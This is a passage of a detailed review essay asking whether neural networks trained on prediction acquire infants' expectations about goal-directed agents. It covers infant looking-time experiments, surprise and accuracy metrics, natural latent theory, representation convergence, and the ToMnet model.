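# Whether machine learning models acquire infant-like expectations about agents from prediction

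## What infants expect of agents, and how the same test is given to a network

By the end of their first year, infants have formed expectations about how others act. An infant who has watched a person reach several times for one of two toys expects the next reach to go to that toy, even after the toy has been moved. An infant who has watched something travel towards a goal expects it to take the shortest path the obstacles allow. Psychologists treat both as expectations about agents, meaning anything whose movements an observer can best predict by assuming that it pursues a goal under constraints, such as a wall in its way or the effort a detour takes.

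A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training changes them until the program's outputs are close to the desired ones. In predictive training, the desired output is whatever comes next, such as the next frame of a video or the next word of a text. This training doesn't require a definition of an agent. Researchers don't yet know whether the network acquires infants' expectations about agents anyway, or what its success or failure would imply about the concept of an agent.

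Part of the disagreement is an old philosophical one about whether infants start with some abstract concepts or develop them later, from knowledge gained through sensation and movement. If a network that began with no concept of agents learned infants' expectations from footage, that would prove that the right kind of experience can be enough, but not that infants learn the same way. A failure would prove even less, since the network might have had too little footage or the wrong kind. The rest of the disagreement is about the tests, because an observer can often answer a question about goals correctly by following a rule that has nothing to do with goals. Psychologists encountered this problem with infants before it came up with networks.

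### Two experiments with infants

Infants cannot report what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. In a violation-of-expectation test, two outcomes follow the same introduction, one that fits the expectation under study and one that breaks it. The researcher compares the observer's surprise at each outcome, treating longer looking as a sign of surprise in infants. The introduction consists of familiarization trials, repeated scenes from which the infant can form an expectation. Some laboratories fix the number of trials, while others continue until the infant habituates, meaning that its looking time has dropped far enough.

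In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward used this method to study goal attribution, the expectation that an agent will keep pursuing the same object after that object has moved. Guajardo and Woodward (2004), in *Is Agency Skin Deep?*, adapted her procedure. The infant faces a small stage with a teddy bear and a ball on two pedestals. An arm enters from the side and grasps one of the toys, for example the bear on the left. Each trial ends when the infant looks away for two seconds. The same reach is repeated until the infant's looking time on three consecutive trials has fallen below half its initial level, or until fourteen trials have passed. The experimenters then swap the toys behind a screen and let the infant see the new arrangement once with no hand present. On some test trials the hand reaches left as before and grasps the ball, while on others it reaches right, along a new path,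 and grasps the bear.

When the hand was bare, Guajardo and Woodward's 7-month-olds looked for 8.7 seconds on average when it grasped the new toy in the old place and for 6.1 seconds when it grasped the old toy in the new place. For 12-month-olds, the figures were 8.1 and 5.4 seconds. These results rule out the idea that infants remember the reach only as a motion or as a visit to a place, because they should then have found the reach to the new place more surprising and looked longer at it.

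Woodward also replaced the hand with rods, arm-shaped screens and mechanical claws, and infants then did not look longer when the toy changed. This makes it less likely that they look longer at a hand reaching for the ball only because the hand had drawn their attention to the bear and they had neglected the ball. A rod touching the bear should draw attention to it much as a hand does, so attention alone is a poor explanation. Guajardo and Woodward made a closer comparison by putting a metallic gold glove on the actor's hand, which left the shape and motion of the grasp unchanged. When only the gloved arm was visible, neither age group treated the reach as aimed at the toy. When the experimenters showed infants that the glove belonged to a person, those who had watched her attentively beforehand did treat the reach that way, as did older infants who could see her during the trials.

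Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, also pointed out that infants in the toy-swap experiment might be telling one end state from another (hand on bear from hand on ball) without understanding that the reach happened in order to get the bear. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, had already argued that to credit an infant with that understanding, one has to show that the infant can work out which new action would be most rational in a situation it has not met before.

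In their computer-animated experiment, a small circle repeatedly approaches a large circle by jumping over a rectangular obstacle between them. Then the experimenters remove the obstacle. In one test scene, the small circle makes the same jump over empty ground. In the other, it goes straight to the large circle, which it has never done before. The 12-month-olds looked longer at the jump, and Csibra, who worked on the experiments, reports the same result for 9-month-olds. This is the efficiency expectation: infants expect an agent to take the path to its goal that takes the least effort, given the obstacles.

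This control differs in kind from Woodward's. The circle still jumps during familiarization, but the obstacle stands behind it instead of in front of it, so the jump serves no purpose. The test scenes are identical to those in the main experiment. If infants just found jumping more interesting than sliding, they would look longer at the jump in the control as well, and they do not. Liu and Spelke (2016) provide evidence that infants are not just following a rule such as "things go straight unless something blocks them". In three experiments with sixty 6-month-olds in total, they found that infants judged a new, curved path by how efficient it was given the current constraints. The infants expected efficiency even from agents that had acted inefficiently before.

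Infants attribute goals to a featureless circle, yet a glove disrupts their goal attribution to a hand, and these findings are in some tension. Perhaps a jump fitted to an obstacle is stronger evidence of a goal than a plain reach, so infants rely less on appearance. This matters for machines because most videos made for networks show simple shapes, with motion as the only cue to a goal.

Looking times are noisy. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of infants' reasoning about objects and agents and found a modest average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, or about two seconds of extra looking. The effect varied moderately between studies, and the evidence of publication bias was mixed.

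### Where the expectations might come from

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, list the main accounts of how infants acquire these expectations. On the core knowledge account, which they take from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, infants have a small set of abstract concepts that belong together: agents cause things to happen, have goals, act efficiently and perceive their surroundings. Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai (2026), in *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs*, describe the nativist part more bluntly, as innate mechanisms dedicated to distinguishing animate from inanimate things and predicting what each will do.

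Other psychologists hold that infants already attribute mental states. Beier and Carey (2013) write that children under two reason about agents in terms of their goals, attention, perceptions and even knowledge. The best-known objection is that the jumping-circle test doesn't require infants to attribute mental states. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) argues that an infant can explain the jump by where it leads, without supposing that the circle wants or believes anything. She needs only to relate the action, the end state and the obstacles, all as she herself sees them. Csibra and Gergely conceded that their evidence could not rule out attribution of mental states, but they proposed a way to test between the two views. If the circle test doesn't call for mental states, autistic children, who have specific difficulty with tests of mental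 states, should still pass it. The objection also implies that passing either experiment is no evidence that a network represents beliefs.

Another view is that infants' expectations about agents come from their own actions. Infants begin to reach for things between three and five months, around the time they begin to pass Woodward's test. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016) reviews the experiment that did most to support this view. Researchers put Velcro mittens on 3-month-olds, who could then pick up Velcro toys by swiping at them. Afterwards, these infants expected an actor in the same mittens to keep pursuing the same toy. Infants who had no training, or who had only watched someone else use the mittens, did not expect this.

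Yet infants also attribute goals to boxes, animated shapes and arms that bend in impossible ways, though they have no first-hand experience of being any of these. Robson and Kuhlmeier conclude that acting helps but cannot be strictly necessary, unless infants extrapolate far from their own actions. Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, describe the findings on infants who cannot yet reach as seemingly contradictory, since mitten training produces the expectations in some studies, while in others infants show them without training. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, add the conceptual worry that if infants learn about other people's goals from their own, we still need to explain how they come to understand their own.

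Woo and colleagues also suggest a resolution, based on experiments with 3-month-olds. They first repeated the toy-swap test with added cues to help the infants: the toys changed colour and a bell rang whenever the actor touched one. Twenty infants still looked about equally long at the reach to the new toy (22.00 seconds) and the reach to the new place (22.02 seconds). But in the standard procedure the bear is always on the left during familiarization, so infants can't tell whether the actor wants the bear or whatever is on the left. When the researchers separated these possibilities, infants of the same age who saw an actor follow one toy to different places expected her to keep pursuing that toy, while those who saw her reach to one place whatever stood there expected her to keep reaching to that place. They drew no such inference from passive movements. The samples are small (117 infants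 over five experiments), but if the result holds, the idea that a reach has some goal comes early, and the expectation that the goal will be an object comes later and may well be learned.

A network trained only on video is like an infant who has watched people reach for objects but has never reached for one. If such a network learned to attribute goals to agents, that would show that first-hand action isn't necessary for every learner, though it might still matter in human development.

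### From looking time to prediction error

Researchers measure a network's surprise by its prediction error, since it has no looking time to measure. The network processes the familiarization trials and then the test video, predicting the next frame at each step. The error is usually the squared difference between the predicted and actual frames, averaged over all the pixels. Some networks predict the agent's next movement instead, and their error is the distance between the predicted and actual movements. The lower a network's error on an outcome, the more it is said to "expect" that outcome.

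A video has many frames, but the comparison needs a single surprise score for each video. The obvious choices are the mean error over all the frames and the largest error on any one frame. The choice between them matters. Suppose an agent in an animation has gone eight times to a red block on the left rather than a blue block on the right, and the blocks then swap places. In the expected video, the agent goes right, to the red block. In the unexpected video, it goes left again, to the blue block. The errors below are invented, but they are typical of what can happen.

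| Frame | Expected outcome | Unexpected outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.04 | 0.032 |

At frame 2 of the unexpected video, the agent turns towards the wrong block and the network makes a large error. The agent then follows a path the network has been shown eight times, so the errors on the remaining frames are small. In the expected video, no frame produces a large error, but the whole path is new, so every frame produces a small one. The unexpected outcome is therefore more surprising when surprise is measured by the maximum error across frames, as it would be to an infant, but the expected outcome is more surprising when the mean error is used.

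Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) chose the maximum in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, a set of animated tests for infants and machines, and Stojnić and colleagues used it again as the counterpart of looking time. Gandhi and colleagues say they chose it because alternatives such as the mean consistently produced lower scores. Using a measure that favored the networks makes a failure more convincing and a success slightly less so. The maximum can also be decided by a single badly drawn frame, such as one where two shapes touch.

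The last step is to compute pairwise accuracy, the share of video pairs in which the network gives the unexpected outcome the higher surprise score. A network that does this for 760 of 1,000 pairs has an accuracy of 76%, and guessing gives 50%. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so scores of 0.09 and 0.05 count the same as scores of 0.0501 and 0.0500. A network can therefore get close to 100% with a very small preference if it is consistent enough. Infants' results are reported as average differences in seconds, so 90% accuracy doesn't mean that a network has a stronger expectation than infants do.

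### Why the wrong answer looks familiar

In both infant experiments, the unexpected outcome repeats something from familiarization (the hand goes to the same side, or the circle makes the same jump), while the expected outcome looks new. Designers of tests for networks deliberately copy this arrangement because the easiest thing for any predictor to learn is that what happened before will happen again. A network that has learned only this will predict the unexpected outcome better than the expected one, and its pairwise accuracy will fall well below 50%. A score that low indicates a definite expectation of the wrong kind, about places or movements, while a score near 50% indicates no useful expectation.

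Kunin and colleagues found that visual novelty alone lengthens infants' looking by about as much as a broken expectation does. When the expected outcome is the one that looks newer, its novelty offsets some of the extra looking that surprise produces at the unexpected outcome, so the measured effect probably understates the infants' surprise.

Making the wrong answer look familiar does not rule out every shortcut. Suppose a network has learned that moving shapes take the shortest open path to the nearest object. It will score at chance on a toy-swap test with both objects equally far away. But it will be right every time on the obstacle test, which has one object on the screen, without tracking what this particular agent was doing. High accuracy on efficient paths is therefore weaker evidence of a concept of agents than high accuracy on the toy swap. The control from the circle experiment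 would expose the shortcut. It shows the needless jump during familiarization, keeps the test videos the same, and checks whether the network's surprise changes as infants' looking does.

Accuracy also measures only how often a network's answers match those chosen by the test's designers. Infants do not always respond as the designers expect, so a network can match the designers where infants do not. Whether the network resembles infants is therefore a separate question, as is how it reached its answers.

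### Built in, or learned, and from what

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, have proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the structure of the world favours certain concepts so strongly that many different learners will arrive at them, however they are built and whatever they are trying to learn. "Agent" is a plausible candidate, because an infant, a dog or a program can predict where a person will be in a minute far better by tracking her goal than by extending her present motion. The hypothesis is a conjecture, and how far it applies to agents depends on conditions that theorists have tried to state formally.

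Whether a network's success supports the hypothesis depends on where its concept came from. Programmers can build the concept in. In inverse planning, they write a program that assumes agents have goals and choose sensible plans, and the program infers a goal by asking which one would make the observed actions a good plan:

P(goal | actions, obstacles) ∝ P(actions | goal, obstacles) × P(goal)

A long detour around a wall is improbable unless the agent wants something on the other side, so seeing the detour makes that goal more probable. A program written to infer goals this way can show that having the concept of a goal is enough to pass the test, but not that the concept can be learned from data, because the programmers supplied it.

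An agent-trained predictor learns from data that consist of agents acting, and often has a component reserved for describing the agent. The first networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested were of this type. They were trained on tens of thousands of short animations of shapes pursuing objects, and one part of each network compressed the familiarization trials into a summary of the agent. The designers did not specify what a goal is, but by giving agents their own data set and component, they supplied a good part of what the network would otherwise have had to discover.

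A generic predictor learns from ordinary video or text, without any component or data designed specifically for agents. If it attributes goals, it supports the natural abstraction hypothesis in a way that the other routes cannot. But every network still has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some generalizations over others that fit its data equally well, and this bias comes from the architecture its designers chose. Ordinary footage also contains far more goal-directed action than a random sample of the physical world would, because people film other people and point the camera at whoever is doing something.

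## When a predictor should come to represent agents and goals

We can expect a predictor to learn about goals because a single goal can explain many different movements. Suppose an animated agent wants a red block and ignores a blue one. Over a hundred scenes, the blocks stand in different places with different walls between them, so the agent takes a hundred different paths. A network could memorize all of these paths and still be unable to predict the next one. If it instead stores the fact that the agent goes to the red block, and combines this with the layout of each scene, it can predict all hundred paths and the next one too. The goal is a hidden variable that appears in no frame but accounts for what the visible movements have in common. A network with limited capacity should therefore predict better if it represents the goal.

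Part of this argument is a theorem and part of it is a guess. The guess is the part about networks.

### The goal as a natural latent

John Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, describes abstraction as summarizing the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant far away. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when different observers must share such a summary. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each observer's latent has to account for everything that connects the two parts. Alice can be sure that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob has chosen, exactly when her latent Λ meets two conditions:

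Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Mediation means that once Λ is known, observing X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂. In the redundancy condition, H is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing one part, and ε is a small number. Either part alone must therefore be enough to work out Λ almost exactly. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is one, because it can be worked out from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and distant chunks share no other information.

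For an agent's goal, let X₁ be one set of trials and X₂ a later set with the same agent, and take the layouts as given. Mediation holds if an observer who knows that the agent wants red learns nothing more about the later set from watching the earlier one. Redundancy holds if either set alone is enough to identify the goal. When agents make mistakes, identifying the goal takes more than one trial. Suppose an agent goes to its preferred block 90% of the time, the layouts vary, and red and blue are initially equally likely goals. The observer's uncertainty about the goal starts at one bit and falls to 0.47 bits after one trial and 0.008 bits after eight.

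*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an earlier post, makes the same point with coins. Three flips of a biased coin have no natural latent, because no single flip reveals the bias. Two batches of 500 flips do have one, because either batch is enough to estimate the bias closely. For agents, the variety of the trials matters as well as their number. If the bear never moves, seeing more reaches toward it doesn't help identify the goal.

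Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any variable that mediates between the two parts determines every variable redundant between them. Intuitively, whatever both blocks reveal must pass through whatever connects them. So if a network's summary of the first block keeps everything relevant to predicting the second, one can work out the agent's goal from that summary, with an error of at most about 0.016 bits in the eight-trial example. This remains true if other things, such as the agent's speed, also carry over from block to block, in which case the goal is one component of the natural latent.

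But being able to work out the goal from a representation is a weak property, because a complete recording of the first block has it too. Wentworth and Lorell use this to prove that redundancy is necessary, since Bob can choose X₁ itself as his latent, and Alice's latent must then be recoverable from X₁. A network that memorized every pixel would satisfy the theorem without having anything worth calling a concept of a goal. The natural latent is the smallest mediator, which should push a network beyond memorization. Wentworth and Lorell expect that predictors with a bottleneck somewhere will often represent natural latents, but this is an intuition they do not prove.

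This has some experimental support. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, only to predict the next symbol in data from processes with hidden states. An ideal predictor of such data keeps a belief state, a probability for each hidden state given everything it has seen so far (for an agent, perhaps 90% red and 10% blue). Shai and colleagues could read these belief states from the networks' internal activity with a simple linear map, although they sometimes had to combine several layers. The belief states also contained information about the whole future, beyond the next symbol.

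*The Belief State Transformer* (2024), however, proves that next-symbol training does not guarantee this. For some data, a next-symbol predictor can work without a compact belief state at the point where it produces its output, and predicting several symbols ahead doesn't remove the problem. The two results are compatible. Networks sometimes learn the hidden variable, but low prediction error doesn't guarantee that they represent it compactly in one place.

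The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, and its guarantee can fail when their predictions are only nearly the same. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with a channel that carries a million bits. One observer is almost certain that the output copies the input, while the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a tiny probability, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either one's mind. That is very little compared with a million bits, yet the first observer's natural latent is the entire message and the second's is empty. A later addition to the post recovers a weak guarantee for latents built in one particular way. A reader objected that two realistic training sets are unlikely to differ like this, which seems right, but the counterexample does show that similar prediction errors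 alone can't guarantee similar concepts.

So far the hidden variable has been one agent's goal, but the concept of an agent applies to many agents. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats general categories in much the same way. One dog may have three legs, but any thousand randomly chosen dogs give about the same estimate of what dogs are generally like. By the same reasoning, any large sample of agents should show how often agents pursue objects rather than places. A learner that has picked up this statistic has expectations about agents it has never seen.

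### Agents and devices

To apply those expectations, the learner has to decide that the new thing is an agent. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this decision into a calculation. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that the same system can be described as a mechanism or as something with beliefs and desires, and that the better description is the one that helps more with prediction. Describing a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained. For a program that plays Go, "it wants to win" is a more useful description than the mechanism, which is an enormous list of numbers, because it is short and helps predict much of what the program does.

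Let x be what the system has observed and y what it has done. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / [M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)]

Here M_d is the probability of the actions averaged over many possible mechanisms, or "devices", and M_g is the probability averaged over many possible goals. Averaging penalizes flexibility because a family of descriptions that could fit almost any behaviour has to spread its probability across many behaviours, leaving little for the one that occurs.

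Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each move of a device depends on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons by a shortest path, with some probability of a wrong move at each step. This is a cruder model of error than the Boltzmann rule, which makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. The table gives the negative logarithm of each trajectory's probability under the device and agent descriptions, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

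| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Better description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92%) |

The gap of 6.85 for the magenta balloon means the agent description makes the trajectory about 940 times as probable. The slow route to the blue balloon also scores as agent-like, because the balloon is so hard to reach that a simple mechanism would be unlikely to get there at all.

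These verdicts depend on which kinds of agents the observer has considered. In another trajectory, the triangle heads for one balloon and then changes course. If the observer allows for agents that switch goals, the agent description scores 30.30 and the device description 64.49, and the lower score wins. If not, the agent description scores 92.14 and the triangle looks like a device. The wall-follower is at a similar disadvantage because none of the four available goals involves walls. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is relative to the observer. Both what counts as an agent and what goal it has therefore depend partly on what the observer already knows.

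### The prior odds in a toy-swap test

In Woodward's display, the competing descriptions are "pursues the object" (O) and "goes to the place" (L). Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

P(O | trials) / P(L | trials) = [P(trials | O) / P(trials | L)] × [P(O) / P(L)]

Suppose an observer watches eight reaches to the bear on the left. Each reach has a probability of, say, 95% whether the actor wants the bear or just goes left. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and familiarization leaves the odds unchanged, however many identical trials the observer watches. If 90 of the 100 agents that the observer watched earlier in life followed objects, it starts and ends with odds of 9 to 1 that the actor wants the bear.

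After the swap, this observer assigns a probability of 0.86 to a reach for the bear in its new place and 0.14 to a reach for the ball in the old place. Surprise, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability, is 0.15 for the first reach and 1.97 for the second, so the observer behaves like Woodward's infants. An observer who had previously watched 90 of 100 agents return to places would reverse these scores after seeing the same eight trials.

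The test therefore measures the prior odds that the learner brought to it. In an infant, these could come from evolution, months of watching people, or the infant's own reaching. In a network, they come from the architecture and earlier training data. If researchers train a network on animations in which nearly every agent follows objects, the researchers have supplied the odds, and passing the test shows that the network can learn a regularity and apply it to a new agent. Learning the regularity from footage that nobody arranged would be a greater achievement.

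If the toys swap just once during familiarization and the actor follows the bear, O gives this a probability of 95% and L gives it 5%, which multiplies the odds of O over L by 19. An observer who started at 9 to 1 moves to 171 to 1, and one who started at 1 to 9 now favours the object by about 2 to 1. Displays of this kind, like those Woo and colleagues showed to 3-month-olds, measure how well a learner uses evidence about a particular agent, which the standard display cannot do.

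The jumping-circle test has the same structure as the standard toy swap. While the obstacle is present, "takes the most efficient path" and "always jumps" both predict a jump, so a preference for one over the other must come from something other than accuracy on those trials.

A learner's predictions also depend on which earlier experience it counts as relevant. A network may predict well how people reach for cups, yet treat an animated disc as a kind of ball and predict its motion from what it learned about balls. Something like this might explain why a gold glove disrupted infants' expectations in Guajardo and Woodward's experiment, if the glove stopped them from seeing the arm as part of a person.

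### Where prediction may fall short

Prediction fails most simply when the training data never separate the two hypotheses. If the objects stay put in every training scene, a network that represents places and one that represents objects make the same predictions, so training favors neither. Which one the network learns then depends on its inductive bias, and more footage of the same kind doesn't change that.

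Shortcuts are harder to detect because they are right most of the time. Suppose the object that an agent wants is also the nearer one in 800 of 1,000 training scenes. A network that has learned to predict that the agent will go to the nearer object is correct in those 800. Learning about goals would improve its predictions only in the other 200, and mostly in the few frames before the agent's direction is clear. Once the agent is moving, a network can predict well by extending the agent's current motion.

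Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, provide the clearest example of such a shortcut, though in physics. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could accurately predict orbits in new solar systems. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's laws should have done this easily. Instead, its force predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the sample of solar systems. In the board game Othello, networks tended to treat different positions alike if they allowed the same next moves. The equivalent for agents would be a network that treats two agents with different goals alike because both are about to step left.

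Vafa and colleagues' method would also work for goals. One could train a video predictor further on a few scenes with arbitrary labels that depend only on the agent's goal. One could then check whether the predictor gives the same label when the agent has the same goal in a new layout, and a different label when only the goal changes.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) replies that the failure with orbits can be fixed. Transformers learn the Newtonian model once researchers build in a few general inductive biases towards, for example, smoothness in space and reliance on the recent past. Choosing these biases takes little knowledge of the law being learned. This is encouraging for the view that a concept of agents needn't be built in, but low prediction error was not enough without the right biases. Nobody knows which general biases would lead a model to represent goals.

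Another difficulty is that the usual training objective weights every pixel equally. Take a frame of 64 by 64 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, in which the agent is a white square of 4 by 4 pixels on black. If the network puts the agent in entirely the wrong place, 32 pixels are off by 1 and the total squared error is 32. If it ignores swaying leaves that change every pixel by 0.1, the total is about 41. A network with limited capacity therefore reduces its error more by modelling the leaves. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a general shift towards networks that predict abstract features of the next frame instead of its pixels. That may help, provided the features encode the position of the small square.

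### Whether different networks converge

If "agent" is a natural abstraction, networks with different designs should learn to represent it. The closest evidence comes from a debate about whether networks converge on shared representations in general. Huh and colleagues started this debate in 2024 with the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that networks converge towards a common statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text.

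Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from comparing how vision and language networks represent 1,001 captioned images. For each image, they list the ten others that a vision network represents most similarly and the ten whose captions a language network represents most similarly. The score is the average share of the two lists that overlaps, which would be 1% for unrelated networks. They found that the overlap grows as networks become more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

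Other researchers think some of the convergence is an artefact. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger networks can score higher by chance. Wider networks look more alike, even when they are unrelated, under measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the items. Deeper networks have more chances of a high score, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling which image goes with which caption, and corrected for it. The convergence in overall arrangement then largely disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours remained. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) casts doubt on that agreement too. With a pool of up to 15 million images to choose from, the best matches in the vision network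 and the language network improved, but they were no longer the same image.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, the most recent contribution, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that both criticisms go too far. The ten nearest neighbours in a pool of millions are much closer than the ten nearest in a pool of a thousand, so a larger pool makes the test stricter. When they let the number of neighbours grow with the pool, the overlap stayed nearly stable in some comparisons. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, it changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop from the features of the individual models, without comparing any two. They conclude that convergence in overall arrangement is an open question.

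*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) claims convergence on a larger scale, based on the shortest set of links that connects all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that two models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one. There is therefore fairly good evidence that networks agree to a limited extent about which things are alike, but much weaker evidence for any broader agreement.

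The agreement might also have little to do with the structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found that untrained ones were more alike (a similarity score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). It attributes the similarity remaining after training to shared architecture and shared statistics in the data. The scores come from a measure of overall arrangement, the kind that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated by width, so I would not rely on them too heavily.

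The same work locates the convergence in the early stages that process the input, before the model reaches a decision. Inferring a goal may well happen later.

Li and colleagues' experiment is more relevant here because their networks learn to predict what happens next. They froze several existing vision networks and trained a separate predictor on the features from each one, in five simulated environments such as mazes and block-pushing. Early in training, the predictors usually resembled one another less than the vision networks did. By the tenth pass through the data, they had often grown more alike again, so training on prediction had itself produced some of the resemblance. The predictor that used ResNet, the only vision network with an older, convolutional design, never resembled the others. It also planned badly, succeeding at block-pushing 26% of the time against 90% for the reference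 model, so it may have learned less. More importantly for goals, Li and colleagues gave every predictor the upcoming action as an input, so none of them needed to infer what anyone wanted.

Even perfect agreement would leave open what the representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores don't settle this. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs in response to both horses and cows on dark nights, something has to make it represent horses rather than horses-or-dimly-lit-cows. Likewise, two networks might sort scenes of agents identically because both have learned which object is nearer.

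### Criteria for spontaneous acquisition

A network acquires the concept of an agent spontaneously if it learns the concept through prediction, without anyone supplying it. Four criteria, if all met, would make a good case that a network has done this.

The training should include no labels for which things are agents or what they want, and agent-trained predictors don't qualify either. Text is an awkward case because a caption such as "she reaches for the cup" identifies both an agent and a goal. Captioned video therefore gives a model help that silent footage doesn't, even if nobody wrote the captions for that purpose.

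The expectations should generalize to agents with unfamiliar shapes and ways of moving, in layouts where it would be wrong to predict that the agent will go to the nearer object or the familiar place. Otherwise, the network may have learned only how one kind of animated figure behaves.

The network should also treat agents and objects differently. If a ball rolls down a slope and stops against the bear, there is no reason to expect it to go to the bear again after the toys swap places. A network that predicts this has learned that moving things keep meeting the same objects, rather than that agents pursue goals. Woodward used rods and claws to control for this with infants, and a network needs a similar control, in which the object moves as much like the agent as possible.

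Agreement across architectures is the most direct evidence about natural abstraction. If only one architecture passes tests of infant-like expectations, its inductive bias may explain the result. That explanation is less likely if several unrelated architectures pass after training on the same footage, though they could still share a bias or a shortcut, or the footage itself could be responsible. The evidence is more convincing if the networks also learn from different footage and make the same mistakes on new scenes.

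## Networks trained to predict simulated agents

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, the network from which most later agent-trained predictors descend, including the first ones that Gandhi and colleagues tested on infant-style animations. It is named after theory of mind, psychologists' term for the ability to attribute mental states such as desires and beliefs to others. Earlier programs that inferred goals mostly relied on inverse planning, which uses a hand-written model of an agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted a network to learn such a model from agents' behavior.

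The agents that ToMnet observes move around mazes of 11 by 11 squares with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. At each step, an agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. In most of the experiments, an episode ends when the agent steps on an object, which counts as consuming it. ToMnet receives the maze as a stack of grids, with one for the walls, one for the agent and one for each object. Because the agent has its own grid, ToMnet doesn't have to find it in the scene, as a network trained on video would. ToMnet also receives the agent's actions, but no information about its rewards, decision rule or identity.

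Each training example contains a few past episodes of one agent, and ToMnet has to predict what that agent will do in a new maze. Researchers call this meta-learning because the network learns how to learn about a new agent quickly. The network's weights can encode what the training agents have in common, which serves as a prior, but the network has to use an agent's past episodes to infer how that agent differs from the others.

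### How ToMnet works

ToMnet has three parts, which train together. The character network, f, turns each past episode τ into a short list of numbers and adds up the lists:

e_char = f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + … + f(τ_N)

This sum is the character embedding. It has only two or eight numbers in these experiments, and the rest of ToMnet receives nothing else about the agent's past.

The mental-state network, g, handles things that change within an episode, such as what the agent has already seen. Its input is the current episode so far, together with the character embedding:

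e_mental = g(current episode up to step t−1, e_char)

The prediction network combines both embeddings with x_t, the present state of the maze, and outputs a probability for each possible action a:

π̂(a | x_t, e_char, e_mental)

It also predicts which objects the agent will consume by the end of the episode and how much of its future time it will spend on each square. This last prediction, the successor representation (SR), counts the near future more heavily than the distant future, at a rate set by a discount factor γ. The training loss for one example adds up the errors on the three predictions with equal weight:

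L = −log π̂(a_t) − Σ_k log p(c_k) − Σ_γ Σ_s SR_γ(s) log ŜR_γ(s)

Here a_t is the action the agent took, c_k records whether it consumed object k, and SR_γ(s) is the share of time it spent on square s. Each term is small if the network gave a high probability to what happened.

The middle term trains ToMnet to predict which object the agent will end up with, which is nearly the same as predicting its goal. In the experiment with goal-seeking agents, ToMnet learned about goals even without this term. Its character embedding also separated agents by preferred object when Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it on the next action alone.

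### Agents with habits and agents with goals

The first agents that Rabinowitz and colleagues used had no goals at all. Each had five fixed probabilities, one for each action, and ignored the maze. A parameter α controlled how lopsided these probabilities tended to be. For such agents, one can calculate the best possible prediction. If the observer has seen N actions and n_a of them were a, then

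P(next action is a) = (n_a + α) / (N + 5α)

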